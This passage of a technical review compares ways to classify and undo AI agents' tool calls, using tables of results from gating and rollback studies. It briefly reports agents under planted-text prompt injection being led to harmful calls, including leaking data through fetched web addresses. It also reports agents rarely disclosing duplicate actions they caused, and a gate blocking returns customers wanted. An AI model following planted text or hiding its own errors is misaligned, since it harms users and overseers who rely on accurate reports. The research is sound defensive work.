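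| R2, compensable | A known further action with a bounded cost that can be known in advance | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without explicit permission |

R3 also includes changes to access rights, credentials, availability and physical objects. A call with several effects takes the class of its most severe one. The classifier also checks a call's arguments, using the ordered rules described earlier.

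To count as exact restoration, a recovery has to meet three requirements:

1. Somebody or something has recorded the full prior state.
2. The agent's user, or whoever the agent acts for, already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log often records the original value but doesn't ensure that the change can be undone. It may record that a customer's address used to be 12 Mill Lane, but the agent may not have permission to edit the address, and the courier may already have collected the new label.

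An operator can lower some calls to R1 by saving the prior state first. The declaration has to specify what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. If the save fails, the classifier returns the call to its original class. The classifier checks only that somebody has confirmed the save. It doesn't make the backup or inspect its contents, so the call is still classed as R1 even if the operator saved the wrong folder.

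The released software differs slightly from the suggested policies. By default, it prompts the user about calls in R2, R3 and R4, and leaves R0 and R1 to the client's existing permissions. So an R4 call gets the same prompt as a refundable hotel booking unless the operator configures something stricter.

### Why deleting a message does not undo its having been read

Suppose an agent posts a spreadsheet of salaries to a company's Slack channel and deletes it two minutes later. The channel contains the same messages as before the post, so the undo is exact if the developer compares only the channel. But the post also changed what people know, and `chat.delete` can't reverse that. A colleague who opened the spreadsheet still knows the salaries, and may have saved the file or told somebody.

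A backup can't undo a disclosure either. The company has the prior state and the authority to restore it, so the first two requirements hold, but somebody has already seen the spreadsheet. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, and don't let an operator lower that classification while the action remains a disclosure.

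This is stricter than Zhai and colleagues' view that a correction can compensate for a sent email. Both positions are reasonable for some messages. A correction repairs most of the damage from an email with the wrong meeting time, and changing a password repairs much of the damage from emailing it. A leaked medical record has no comparable remedy. A gate that receives only the tool's name can't distinguish these emails, so R4 is the safer label before the call. After a mistake, though, an agent that took "irreversible" to mean nothing could be done would skip a useful correction.

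The strict rule also has a gap. Waghmare and Sufi classify a change that triggers a notification by how recoverable the change itself is. Moving a meeting could therefore count as restorable even if the move automatically emails Ana the new time, whereas emailing her the new time directly would be irreversible, although she learns the same thing. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between these cases needs clearer guidance.

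### What came back in the recovery experiments

The same researchers tested whether particular undo actions work, using small files, databases and web pages that they made for the purpose.

#### Files that somebody edits later

The file experiment matches the case of the shared report almost exactly. Waghmare and Sufi had a program make an edit in the agent's place, then tried three ways to undo it. The first restored the whole saved copy. The second restored it only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to work out who changed what. They tested each method on four versions of the file in four situations, making 48 observations.

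| After the agent's edit | Whole saved copy | Saved copy, only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Somebody edits a separate paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Somebody edits the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

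Every cell in the table describes all four versions of the file. In the remaining situation, the program couldn't save a copy beforehand, so the call fell back to R4 and the program withheld the edit in all 12 observations.

The merge succeeds if the two edits commute and otherwise stops. But it compares the edits by their position in the text, so it can miss a connection in meaning. If Ben notices that a paragraph is missing and writes the same information into the introduction, the merge will still restore the paragraph, and the report will contain that information twice.

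The four versions differed only in character set and line endings, so the 48 observations amount to far fewer independent tests. Because the edits came one after another, the experiment also doesn't show what happens if somebody types while the undo is running.

#### Git commits and database tables

Waghmare and Sufi ran six real tools for Git and SQLite through MCP servers in 16 scenarios, each with two sets of test data. A complete repeat gave the same results.

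Git's usual way to undo a commit is a soft reset, which moves the branch back by one commit and leaves the files alone. After an ordinary commit, it restored everything the researchers measured, including a file whose staged version (the one marked for the next commit) differed from the version on disk. But when the commit completed a merge of two branches, the soft reset lost the markers of the pending merge in 2 of 2 cases. The files looked right, but without those markers, Git would have recorded the next commit as an ordinary one instead of a merge. This is the exception mentioned earlier, so the R1 label for this tool needs a condition.

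The soft reset failed differently when a colleague had committed after the agent. Because it moved the branch back by one commit, it removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this, but when it wasn't, the undo was left to a person.

SQLite provides an example of each of the three choices. Creating an ordinary table and then dropping it restored the database. When the table numbered its rows automatically (the `AUTOINCREMENT` option), dropping it left behind an empty internal table, `sqlite_sequence`. Few users would mind, but the result isn't exact if the comparison includes that table. When somebody had added a row to the new table before the undo, dropping the table erased that row. The database then matched its original state, so a test that compared only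 the original and final states would have passed the undo in 2 of 2 cases.

Changes to existing rows were easier to undo safely. The tool made each update permanent before returning, so a later `ROLLBACK` command had nothing to roll back. The researchers instead saved the old value and restored it only if the row still contained the agent's value. For the earlier example of a halved price, that would look roughly like this:

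```
UPDATE products SET price = 9.99
WHERE id = 7 AND price = 5.00;
```

If a colleague has since set the price to 8.50, the condition matches no row and the colleague's price stays in place, as it did in both of the researchers' test cases. If the colleague changed a different product, the undo restores this product's price and leaves the other product unchanged.

A condition like this protects later writes but not later reads. If forty customers bought the product at 5.00, the row still contains 5.00, so the undo goes ahead and leaves forty orders at the wrong price. The orders are what Korth and colleagues call dependent transactions, and somebody has to decide whether to honour them.

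#### Drafts in a closed browser tab

An agent that controls a browser can close a tab where the user was writing. Whether the draft returns depends on how the page stores text and how the agent reopens the tab. Waghmare and Sufi tested two short drafts in a plain text box with four kinds of storage, and in a rich text editor that saved nothing.

| How the page stored the draft | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Restoring the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Restoring the closed tab, Safari |
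|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| For the current session | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| On every keystroke, on the computer | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| After the first edit only | First edit | Full draft | First edit |
| Not at all, in a rich text editor | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Restarting the browser with the same user profile recovered less of the draft than restoring the tab. After a restart in Chromium and Firefox, the full draft came back only if it had been saved on every keystroke. None of it came back with a fresh profile.

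The researchers ran 46 cases in Chromium, 46 in Firefox and 20 in Safari, and repeated all of them. They operated Safari through its normal menus and the other two through automation software, so the difference may not come from the browsers themselves. Their registry, which assigns a class to each tool, puts closing a browser tab in class R3. That looks too strict for a page that saves on every keystroke and may be too lenient for a rich text editor with unsaved changes. An agent can't tell which kind of page it is closing from a call that contains only "close".

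### How far to trust the labels

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of these, 333 are R0, 115 are R4, and only 88 fall in the three classes in between. The researchers checked whether MCP's standard hints could produce the same classification. They assigned read-only tools to R0, tools that deal with the outside world to R4, and the rest to R1 or R3 depending on whether the hints marked them as destructive. No combination of hints produces R2, because none of them describes compensation.

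The two methods gave different classes for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, or about a quarter. Whether the agent asks before acting matters more to a user. If approval were required from R2 upwards, relying on the hints would have skipped it for 20 tools that needed it under the registry, and required it for 41 that didn't. Ten of the 20 were classed as read-only by the hints and irreversible by the registry.

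This shows that the choice of method matters but not which method is right, because the registry's labels are drafts that its developers wrote with AI assistance. Waghmare and Sufi planned to compare ratings from three independent people but didn't do so. Instead, the only reviewer was Sufi, a coauthor, who went through 150 of the tools. He approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of them, rated nine interactively and left two unrated. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower.

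Most of the disagreement is over tools that the registry labels R1 to R3, where only 17 of 80 ratings matched, compared with 58 of 68 for tools labelled R0 or R4. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable in the registry, the reviewer kept that label for one. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about boundary and tolerance, such as who might have observed a change and who was able to reverse it. People seem to recognise harmless or irreversible calls fairly easily, but they find it much harder to agree that something can be restored exactly.

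### How often the user has to approve

A policy that asks the user about everything is safe only as long as the user keeps reading the prompts. To estimate how often users would be interrupted, Waghmare and Sufi went through 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks and counted the calls at which each policy would have asked. Of these runs, 949 contained text planted to make the agent do something harmful, and the other 1,209 were ordinary tasks.

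They compared their gate with a simple rule that requires confirmation before every write. The gate also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, a call that could send data out counts as R4 unless the operator has approved the destination.

| Policy | Prompts in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful calls that it would have stopped to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
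| Ask about every write | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Reversibility classes with tracking | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the responsible call in 29 of them. The gate caught all 29 only because it treats fetching a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can put stolen data into the address. When the researchers treated fetching as ordinary reading, the gate missed 11 of those calls and caught 18, the same number as the simple rule.

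The classes also didn't reduce the number of prompts. Users get about 1.6 prompts per ordinary run under both policies. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt under the gate and 118 under the simple rule. That isn't surprising if few tools are restorable, because the gate lets through only R1 writes.

Saving copies in advance should help by moving more calls into R1, but it removed only one prompt from the ordinary runs, compared with 14 from the runs with planted text. An agent under attack can make an exactly restorable change that the user never wanted. The gate lets it make that change before the user is told, so the user has to read the notification to catch it.

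The recordings all come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also can't show what a user would have answered or how the agent would have continued after a refusal.

### POLAR's graded score

POLAR, the gate described earlier that blocks calls it can't find a way to reverse, uses numerical scores instead of the names used in the Reversibility Classes. It scores each step *u* of the reverse sequence it finds in its hand-written catalogue. Kang and colleagues define *w* as a weight between 0 and 1 for the catalogue author's confidence in a declaration, and *ℓ* as a weight for any remaining loss, such as a fee.

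| What the author declared | Score *φ*(*u*) |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses this one | *w* |
| The call can be reversed while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for this one, at a loss | *w* × (1 − *ℓ*) |
| The call uses something up for good | 0 |
| The call has an effect on the outside world, such as a delivered email | 0 |

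The score of a whole sequence *π* is that of its weakest step:

*φ*(*π*) = min *φ*(*u*) over all steps *u* in *π*.

POLAR allows a call only if its score is at least 0.80. Suppose the author is 95% confident that cancelling a booking compensates for making it. If the cancellation fee has a weight of 0.10, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and POLAR allows the booking. If the weight is 0.20, the score is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and POLAR blocks it.

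Taking the minimum means that one irreversible step is enough to block a call, and that small losses don't add up in the score. Five cancellations at 0.855 each score the same as a single one, although the user pays five fees. POLAR does add up the losses when it chooses between sequences that pass, but the total can't cause a refusal.

#### What the gate did to task performance

On airline tasks, the four weaker models' mean reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 with POLAR, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 0.35 to 0.46. The two strongest models lost 0.07 and 0.12 on airline tasks, and 0.24 and 0.21 on retail tasks.

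The retail losses probably occurred because POLAR blocked actions that customers wanted. It most often blocked returns and exchanges there, because the author had declared them to have outside effects. Whether a return can be reversed afterwards hardly matters to a customer who wants to send back a pair of shoes. Across all the tests, POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, about half for lack of a reverse sequence and nearly all the rest for an outside effect. Kang and colleagues did not have anyone judge which of those calls would have done harm.

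The gains on airline tasks may have little to do with finding reverse sequences. In separate runs with Qwen3-8B, the full gate raised the reward by 0.080. The researchers then allowed only exact, unconditional inverses. The airline catalogue contains none, so the gate refused practically every change, and the reward rose by 0.087. A weak agent apparently makes so many wrong changes that blocking nearly every change helps about as much as blocking only those that can't be reversed.

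### A score or a class

POLAR's graded scores give the operator no finer a choice than five named classes would, and they are less informative than names. The 979 sequences it accepted had only four different scores: 1.000, 0.990, 0.855 and 0.810. The operator can set the threshold anywhere, but thresholds of 0.86 and 0.98 would accept the same sequences, while a small move past one of the four values can exclude a whole group of tools. In a separate set of logged decisions, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the share of airline decisions with an acceptable sequence from 37% to 18% and left the retail share at 100%. Raising it again to 0.90 cut the retail share to 49% and left the airline share unchanged.

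They also combine the chance that an undo will work with its cost, which a user would want to know separately. A score of 0.81 could mean that the undo will certainly work but cost something, or that it is free but may not work. R2 always means a known action at a bounded cost, but it covers both a fee of 5 and a fee of 500, which is presumably why its policy includes a budget. The fee itself is a graded score that a user can understand.

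Zhai and colleagues sort calls into four named classes and give the whole task a reversibility ratio, which is the share of its tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. They conclude that an agent making *n* calls should expect at least (1 − ratio) × *n* of them to cause an unavoidable loss if the user changes their mind. This holds only if the agent uses the tools that cause such losses at least in proportion to their number. For example, with nine harmless tools and one for booking flights, the ratio is 0.9, so the formula predicts a loss from at least one call in ten. An agent that never books will make no such calls, while one that spends half its calls on booking will make far more than one in ten.

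For now, named classes that each carry a penalty seem easier to defend, mainly because a reviewer can disagree with a particular one. Sufi's review showed which labels were questionable. Choosing POLAR's weights required the same judgements, but nobody has reviewed them that way.

The most direct way to compare the score with the classes would be to run the undo actions. The airline and retail databases in POLAR's tests are simulated, so Kang and colleagues could copy them, run each accepted call and its reverse sequence, and record any remaining differences and whether any later change had disappeared. If sequences scoring 0.81 failed noticeably more often than those scoring 0.855, the score would contain information that is lost when both are simply classed as "compensable". If failures depended only on the kind of relation declared, the classes would be enough.

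Several people would also have to label the same tools independently, after agreeing on what state to compare and who counts as an outsider. If they still couldn't agree on R1, reporting a more precise number would only hide the disagreement. A trial with real users would have to compare both methods with the two crude rules that did well in these studies: asking about every write and refusing nearly every change. The trial should allow each method the same number of prompts and count the harmful calls that got through and the tasks users finished.

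## Undoing a sequence of calls when something has failed

An agent can have a good undo for every call and still fail to undo a whole task. Suppose it has made ten calls when something goes wrong, and each undo works with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* of them work with probability *pⁿ*, and

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If each undo works 98% of the time, independently of the others, nearly one in five rollbacks of ten calls will fail to undo at least one of them. For all ten undos to work in 99% of rollbacks, each would have to work about 99.9% of the time.

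Real failures are rarely independent. If all ten calls use the same stored pair, one mistake in it may make all ten undo actions fail. An expired access token may do the same. In the extreme case, 98% of rollbacks succeed completely and 2% fail completely. The average is still 0.2 failed undo actions per rollback, as with independent failures, but a user would find the rare total failure much harder to repair by hand.

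### The order of the undo actions

A rollback can also go wrong when every undo is exact, if the undos run in the wrong order. Suppose an agent cuts a price from 10 to 8 and later from 8 to 5, and each undo writes back the price that its call replaced. If the agent undoes the later cut first, the price goes to 8 and then to 10. If it undoes the earlier cut first, the price goes to 10 and then ends at 8 instead of the original 10.

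Reverse order works because each undo then starts from the state that its own call left behind. With two actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ and their exact inverses *u*₁ and *u*₂,

*u*₁(*u*₂(*a*₂(*a*₁(*s*)))) = *u*₁(*a*₁(*s*)) = *s*.

Many tasks don't need to be undone in strict reverse order. It makes no difference whether an agent first cancels a flight or an unrelated restaurant booking. Dependency order requires only that the agent undo each call before undoing the calls it relied on. Reversing the whole log always satisfies this, since a call can rely only on calls before it. To use dependency order, the agent needs a record of which calls relied on which, and a dependency missing from that record can lead to the wrong order. But the same record lets the agent undo part of a task and keep the rest.

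SagaLLM keeps a record of this kind, and Chang and Geng give each link a condition that can combine several earlier steps. For example, a hotel booking in Cologne might depend on both the train there and having enough money left. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that has acted on a false memory. It traces which plans and actions drew on the memory, keeps those that other trusted information also supports, and redoes the affected steps that matter for the answer. This repairs only the agent's memory and record of the task, so a hotel booked for the wrong week still needs a cancellation call.

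The order is harder to determine when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. If one agent has booked a conference room and another has invited guests to it, the first agent's log doesn't contain the invitations.

### RAC's rollback on the half-booked trip

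For the trip whose car booking fails, the log in Perera and colleagues' RAC might look like this (the references are invented):

| Call | Reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `book_flight` | confirmation `K7QX2M` | completed |
| `book_hotel` | reservation `H204` | completed |
| `book_car` | no cars available | failed |

RAC writes each entry before it makes the call, marks it as pending, and updates it when the reply arrives. After the car booking fails, it does the following:

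1. It decides whether the error is temporary, using error codes and a model. If so, it waits and tries the call again.
2. If that doesn't help, it prompts the model for an alternative tool, such as another rental company's.
3. If that also fails, it builds an execution graph of the completed calls from the log and sorts them so that each call comes before the ones it depended on.
4. It goes through the sorted list. For each call, it finds the compensating tool, takes the arguments from the logged inputs and reply, and runs it. Here it cancels `H204` and then `K7QX2M`.
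5. It adds a report of the failure and the cancellations to the agent's context.

The report matters because the agent continues its task after the rollback. Perera and colleagues describe an agent that changes a customer's flight and hotel and then charges a change fee. If the hotel change fails and RAC reverses the flight change, the agent needs the report so that it doesn't charge the fee.

RAC sorts calls by position in the log, so in practice it undoes the latest call first. It also undoes every call in the task, so if the agent had ordered a suitcase earlier, RAC would try to cancel that too, although the traveller may still want it. Perera and colleagues argue that a partial rollback would seldom help, because RAC has already retried the failed call and looked for an alternative. But RAC only looks for other tools to do the failed step, and a traveller might be happy to keep the flight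 and hotel and take a bus.

### When a compensation fails

Suppose the hotel refuses the cancellation because the deadline has passed. In RAC's published pseudocode, the first failed compensation ends the rollback, and RAC reports the error to the user. The flight therefore stays booked, even though cancelling it doesn't depend on the hotel.

Stopping early can leave much more behind than the failure itself. Take ten undo actions that each work with probability 0.98. If the system carries on after a failure, an average of 0.2 calls per rollback remain in effect. If it stops at the first failure, the expected number of calls that it undoes is

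0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 8.96,

so about 1.04 remain, roughly five times as many.

The C# system described earlier, which ignores a failed undo and runs the rest, would cancel the flight but leave the user unaware of the hotel bill. It would probably be better to continue with every undo that doesn't depend on the failed one, then tell the user exactly which calls were not undone. For example, an agent that can't remove a file shouldn't go on to delete the folder that contains it, but it can still run unrelated undos.

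An operator can prevent some of these failures. In the five-plane architecture, permission for an action also covers its compensation. Under this rule, an agent that may book a hotel may also cancel the booking, although the hotel's cancellation deadline still applies.

### How RAC and SagaLLM performed

Chang and Geng's dinner and wedding tests, mentioned earlier, used four problems from REALM-Bench, a collection of planning and scheduling tasks. In March 2025, they compared schedules from four models with how SagaLLM would handle the same events, but they don't report how often SagaLLM succeeded.

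In the wedding problem, a driver, Pat, reaches the airport at 12:40, and an accident at 1:00 triples travel times nearby. DeepSeek R1 made a mistake that is relevant to undo. Its revised plan had Pat setting out after the alert for the airport, where Pat had already arrived. SagaLLM and RAC both guard against this kind of mistake by keeping the log outside the model.

Perera and colleagues ran RAC, SagaLLM and two agents built with LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, all on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One LangGraph agent was plain, and the other was prompted to recover from failures and given examples.

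On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM each succeeded on 97% of airline tasks and at least 98% of retail and telecom tasks. The plain agent succeeded on 82% of airline tasks, 90% of retail tasks and 45% of telecom tasks. An agent could also count as successful by handing the customer to a human when it couldn't complete the request. On telecom tasks, SagaLLM completed only 2% of runs without a handoff, while RAC completed 99% but used 176,000 tokens per task to SagaLLM's 100,000. This is a large practical difference, but Perera and colleagues think it comes from RAC's recovery prompts, so it is weak evidence about whether RAC's undo actions were right.

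They then gave each system three attempts at each of five REALM-Bench problems. In the main results, RAC and both LangGraph agents succeeded every time, and SagaLLM failed once. These problems evidently didn't need a recovery layer. SagaLLM used far more tokens and time, though. On the Thanksgiving dinner problem without a disruption, it used 238,000 tokens and took nearly ten minutes, while RAC used 9,000 tokens and took 15 seconds.

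The three problems they added are more informative because the instructions don't list the failures that will occur. Two involve scheduling jobs on machines that break down, and the third is a group booking.

| Successful runs out of three | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC, pairs found by the model | RAC, handwritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
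| Machines break down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Third of three bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Not reported |

RAC did best overall, plausibly because it responds to failures as they occur, whereas SagaLLM plans the whole task and has to plan again when something unexpected happens. In an extra run of the permanent-breakdown problem without limits on tokens or planning, SagaLLM planned ten times, used 5 million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up.

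The comparison isn't independent, however. Three of the four researchers work at WSO2, the software company that publishes RAC's code, and the team designed the three problems on which RAC's lead is clearest. Some of SagaLLM's failures may also come from the team's repairs to it, which included writing the step that starts its booking phase and fixing errors in the code it generated. The team wrote to SagaLLM's developers but received no reply. They published the modified code, so others can check it.

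#### Who should write the pair

The last two columns of the table belong to the comparison of model-found and handwritten pairs discussed earlier, in which both versions succeeded equally often in the main results. The number of compensations differed much more on the four problems where either version recorded any:

| Compensations recorded | Pairs found by the model | Handwritten pairs |
|---|---|---|
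| Wedding with a traffic alert | 8 | 6.33 |
| Thanksgiving with a delayed flight | 0 | 6.00 |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | 0 | 3.33 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 | 0.33 |

An agent can pass the group booking problem only by undoing earlier calls, so it would have been a much better test of the model's pairs. However, it's the only problem with no result for handwritten pairs.

#### The group booking

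In this problem, the agent has to book unrelated flights for three people, one at a time. The test makes the third booking fail every time, so the agent must cancel the first two and leave nothing booked.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and the LangGraph agents in none. RAC recorded 15 compensations, which appears to be an average per run, although a single clean rollback needs only two. The agent probably booked the flights again after each rollback, hit the same failure, and had to cancel them again.

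Perera and colleagues reran the problem with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, and all four systems failed in all three runs. They suggest that hallucinations explain the cases where the stronger model did worse, but they don't break the failures down. GPT-5.4 may have chosen the wrong cancellation tool or reference, or kept trying to complete the booking.

The difference between the two models may also be due to chance. With three runs per model, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 9% to 99% after two successes and 0% to 71% after none. If RAC worked equally well with both models and succeeded in two of the six runs overall, both successes would be with the same model 40% of the time.

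### Calls whose confirmation never arrives

RAC's log shows which calls failed, but a call marked as failed may have taken effect, like the subscription charge described at the start. Engineers call this a lost acknowledgment. If the rental company booked the car but its reply got lost, RAC's pseudocode suggests it would probably treat the timeout as a temporary error and book again. The traveller would then have two cars booked, with only one in the log. If the trip later fell through, RAC would cancel only the logged booking.

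Pairing each call with an undo call can't help the agent cancel a possible second booking when it doesn't know whether that booking exists and never received its reservation number.

#### Idempotency keys

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with a call so that the server carries out repeated copies only once:

```
book_car(type="compact", key="trip-17-car")
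    reply lost
book_car(type="compact", key="trip-17-car")
    reply: reservation="C88"
```

If the reply to a car booking is lost and the agent resends the call with the same key, the server finds the key in its records and doesn't book a second car. If the server has also stored its first reply, it can return the reservation number, which the agent needs to undo the booking. The undo call should have its own key, since its reply can get lost too.

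The agent has to reuse a key when it retries a call and choose a new one when it wants a second car. In *UndoBench*, Sah and colleagues calculated each key from the task, the tool's name and the arguments. The key therefore stays the same after a crash, but a user who wants two identical gift cards in one task would receive only one.

#### What UndoBench measured

Sah and colleagues ran each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a lost acknowledgment. Their main study comprised 2,880 such pairs, covering 12 workflows and two small Llama models. Without the fault, agents succeeded in 2,406 runs, or 83.54%. The researchers then asked how many of those tasks the agents also completed when the confirmation was lost:

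1,124 / 2,406 ≈ 46.72%.

This conditional recovery rate excludes tasks that an agent couldn't do anyway, so it separates difficulty with the task from difficulty with the fault.

| Response to the error | Conditional recovery | Trials with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call up to three times | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Repeat it with an idempotency key | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Keep a local journal of calls | 43.89% | 51.67% |

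The keys seem to help only a little because just three of the 12 workflows used a server that supported them. In those three, agents with keys recovered every time and caused no duplicates. In three others, the software itself prevented duplicates; for example, a database refused to create the same table twice. The other six had no protection, and sending a key made no difference.

Sah and colleagues then added server support for keys to all 12 workflows and tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Conditional recovery rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, with no duplicates in 960 trials. This support evidently matters far more than improving how the agent handles errors. In most of the remaining failures, the model gave an invalid response before calling any tool.

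Using the journal worked little better than repeating the call, because the journal recorded only what the agent had sent, not whether the server had acted.

#### Checking before trying again

When an error leaves it unclear whether a call worked, an agent can sometimes check. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) put a small program between the agent and its tools. After such an error, the program checks whether the intended result already exists and repeats the call only if it doesn't.

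Models can do this without such a program when the service allows it. Li (2026) found in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that frontier models check before they retry and handle an ordinary lost confirmation correctly. Weaker models don't, though an explicit instruction helps. The high duplicate rates in UndoBench are therefore partly due to a rule that repeats the call after any error, and a frontier model allowed to check first would probably create fewer duplicates.

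If an agent checks for a booking while its request is still on its way to the server, it finds none, tries again and ends up with two. Li found that waiting is slow and still doesn't solve the problem completely, so the service needs to accept an idempotency key. Agents also rarely reported the duplicates they had caused, so the user may not know there is anything to undo.

Sah and colleagues added a check of this kind to UndoBench. In seven of the 12 workflows, the check couldn't determine whether the change had gone through. It didn't repeat the call in those cases, and the agents recovered every time. This success was partly due to the test, in which the change had always gone through. If it hadn't, not repeating the call would have left the work undone.

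#### Calls that stop halfway

A fault can also interrupt a call partway through its changes. In four workflows where this could happen, retries, keys and the journal never led to a recovery. The check worked in only one of them, a switch to a new version of a cloud service. In another, Git left a lock file that blocked further attempts, and the agent had no way to remove it.

Half-finished calls are a problem for undo pairs too, because a developer usually writes the undo for a completed call. An undo for uploading a file might delete the file, but an interrupted upload can leave fragments that don't yet count as a file. The developer would need to declare a separate cleanup call for the fragments.

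UndoBench's results don't measure how accurate undo pairs are, because its tools had no declared inverse calls. UndoBench lists faults during compensation as one of its five fault types but doesn't test them. It also introduces only one fault per run, so a run can't include a failed booking followed by a failed cancellation. None of the three problems RAC adds makes a cancellation fail either, so the difference between stopping and continuing remains untested.

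### When the user changes the request halfway

An agent may also have to undo part of a task when every call has worked. Zhai and colleagues tested this with planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report, each of which took 12 to 15 steps. As soon as the agent had done something it couldn't exactly undo, the user made a request that conflicted with it. For example, after the agent sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user might ask for an outdoor barbecue.

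One method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and has no exact inverse. It undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, then replans the rest. Over the whole test with DeepSeek-V3, another model gave this method 3.07 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again. The method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, while starting again discarded 11.41.

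They also varied the share of tools that were harmless or exactly reversible:

| Share | Knew the final request from the start | Rolled back to the conflict | Started again | Carried on without undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.89 | 3.70 | 3.93 | 3.70 |
| 0.75 | 3.83 | 3.06 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| 0.50 | 3.52 | 2.84 | 2.80 | 2.96 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.67 | 2.92 |

Quality was lower when fewer tools were reversible, as Zhai and colleagues predicted, but some of that drop was unrelated to undo. Quality scores also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, for agents that knew the final request from the start and so had nothing to undo. The gap between those agents and the ones that rolled back was 0.19 when every tool was reversible. As fewer tools were reversible, it widened to 0.77 and then narrowed to 0.44. The paper's text gives the last gap as 0.87, which doesn't match its table.

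Rolling back was clearly better than carrying on at only one of the four levels. The tie at 1.00 follows from the method's design, because it looks only for actions without an exact inverse, and that level has none. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rolling back scored 2.07 and ignoring the user's new request scored 2.08. The method has the advantage of saving completed work, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that undoing a conflicting action improves the final result.

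It also can't show how often undo actions fail, since the tools were simulated and their reversibility was labelled in advance. The published algorithm undoes actions from oldest to newest. With the two price cuts described earlier, that order would leave the price at 8 instead of 10.

### Separating a wrong pair, wrong inputs and a wrong order

When RAC fails to undo a group booking, the result doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong cancellation tool, gave it the wrong reference or ran the calls in the wrong order. An experiment could separate these causes by replacing each part with a version known to be correct:

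| Part | Version under test | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Undo pair | The model chooses the tool | A developer has declared and tested it |
| Inputs | The model fills in the arguments | A tested mapping fills them in |
| Order | The system's own order | An order that someone has checked against the dependencies |

This gives eight combinations. Testing them all is better than replacing one part at a time, because one mistake can hide another. If the model has chosen the wrong tool, giving it the right reservation number won't help.

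The researchers would record an agent's calls once, up to the failure, save the state of the simulated services, and start all eight rollbacks from that state. The agent's choices before the failure then couldn't affect the comparison, though they may have in RAC's tests. After each rollback, a program would compare the final state with the correct one. Some tasks would have to include calls that must be undone in a particular order, such as repeated changes to the same price. The group booking doesn't test this because the agent can cancel its three unrelated flights in any order.

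Three runs would be far too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in complete rollbacks from 60% to 80%, at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 82 runs with each version of a part. Every run includes one version of each of the three parts, so the same 164 runs could test all three, with about 21 runs per combination. These runs should cover many different tasks, because repeating one task mostly measures performance on that task. Measuring how the mistakes interact would take more runs.

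Another set of runs could use the correct undo pairs, inputs and order, but make one cancellation fail or lose its confirmation. If any effects remained after those runs, a better undo pair could not have removed them.
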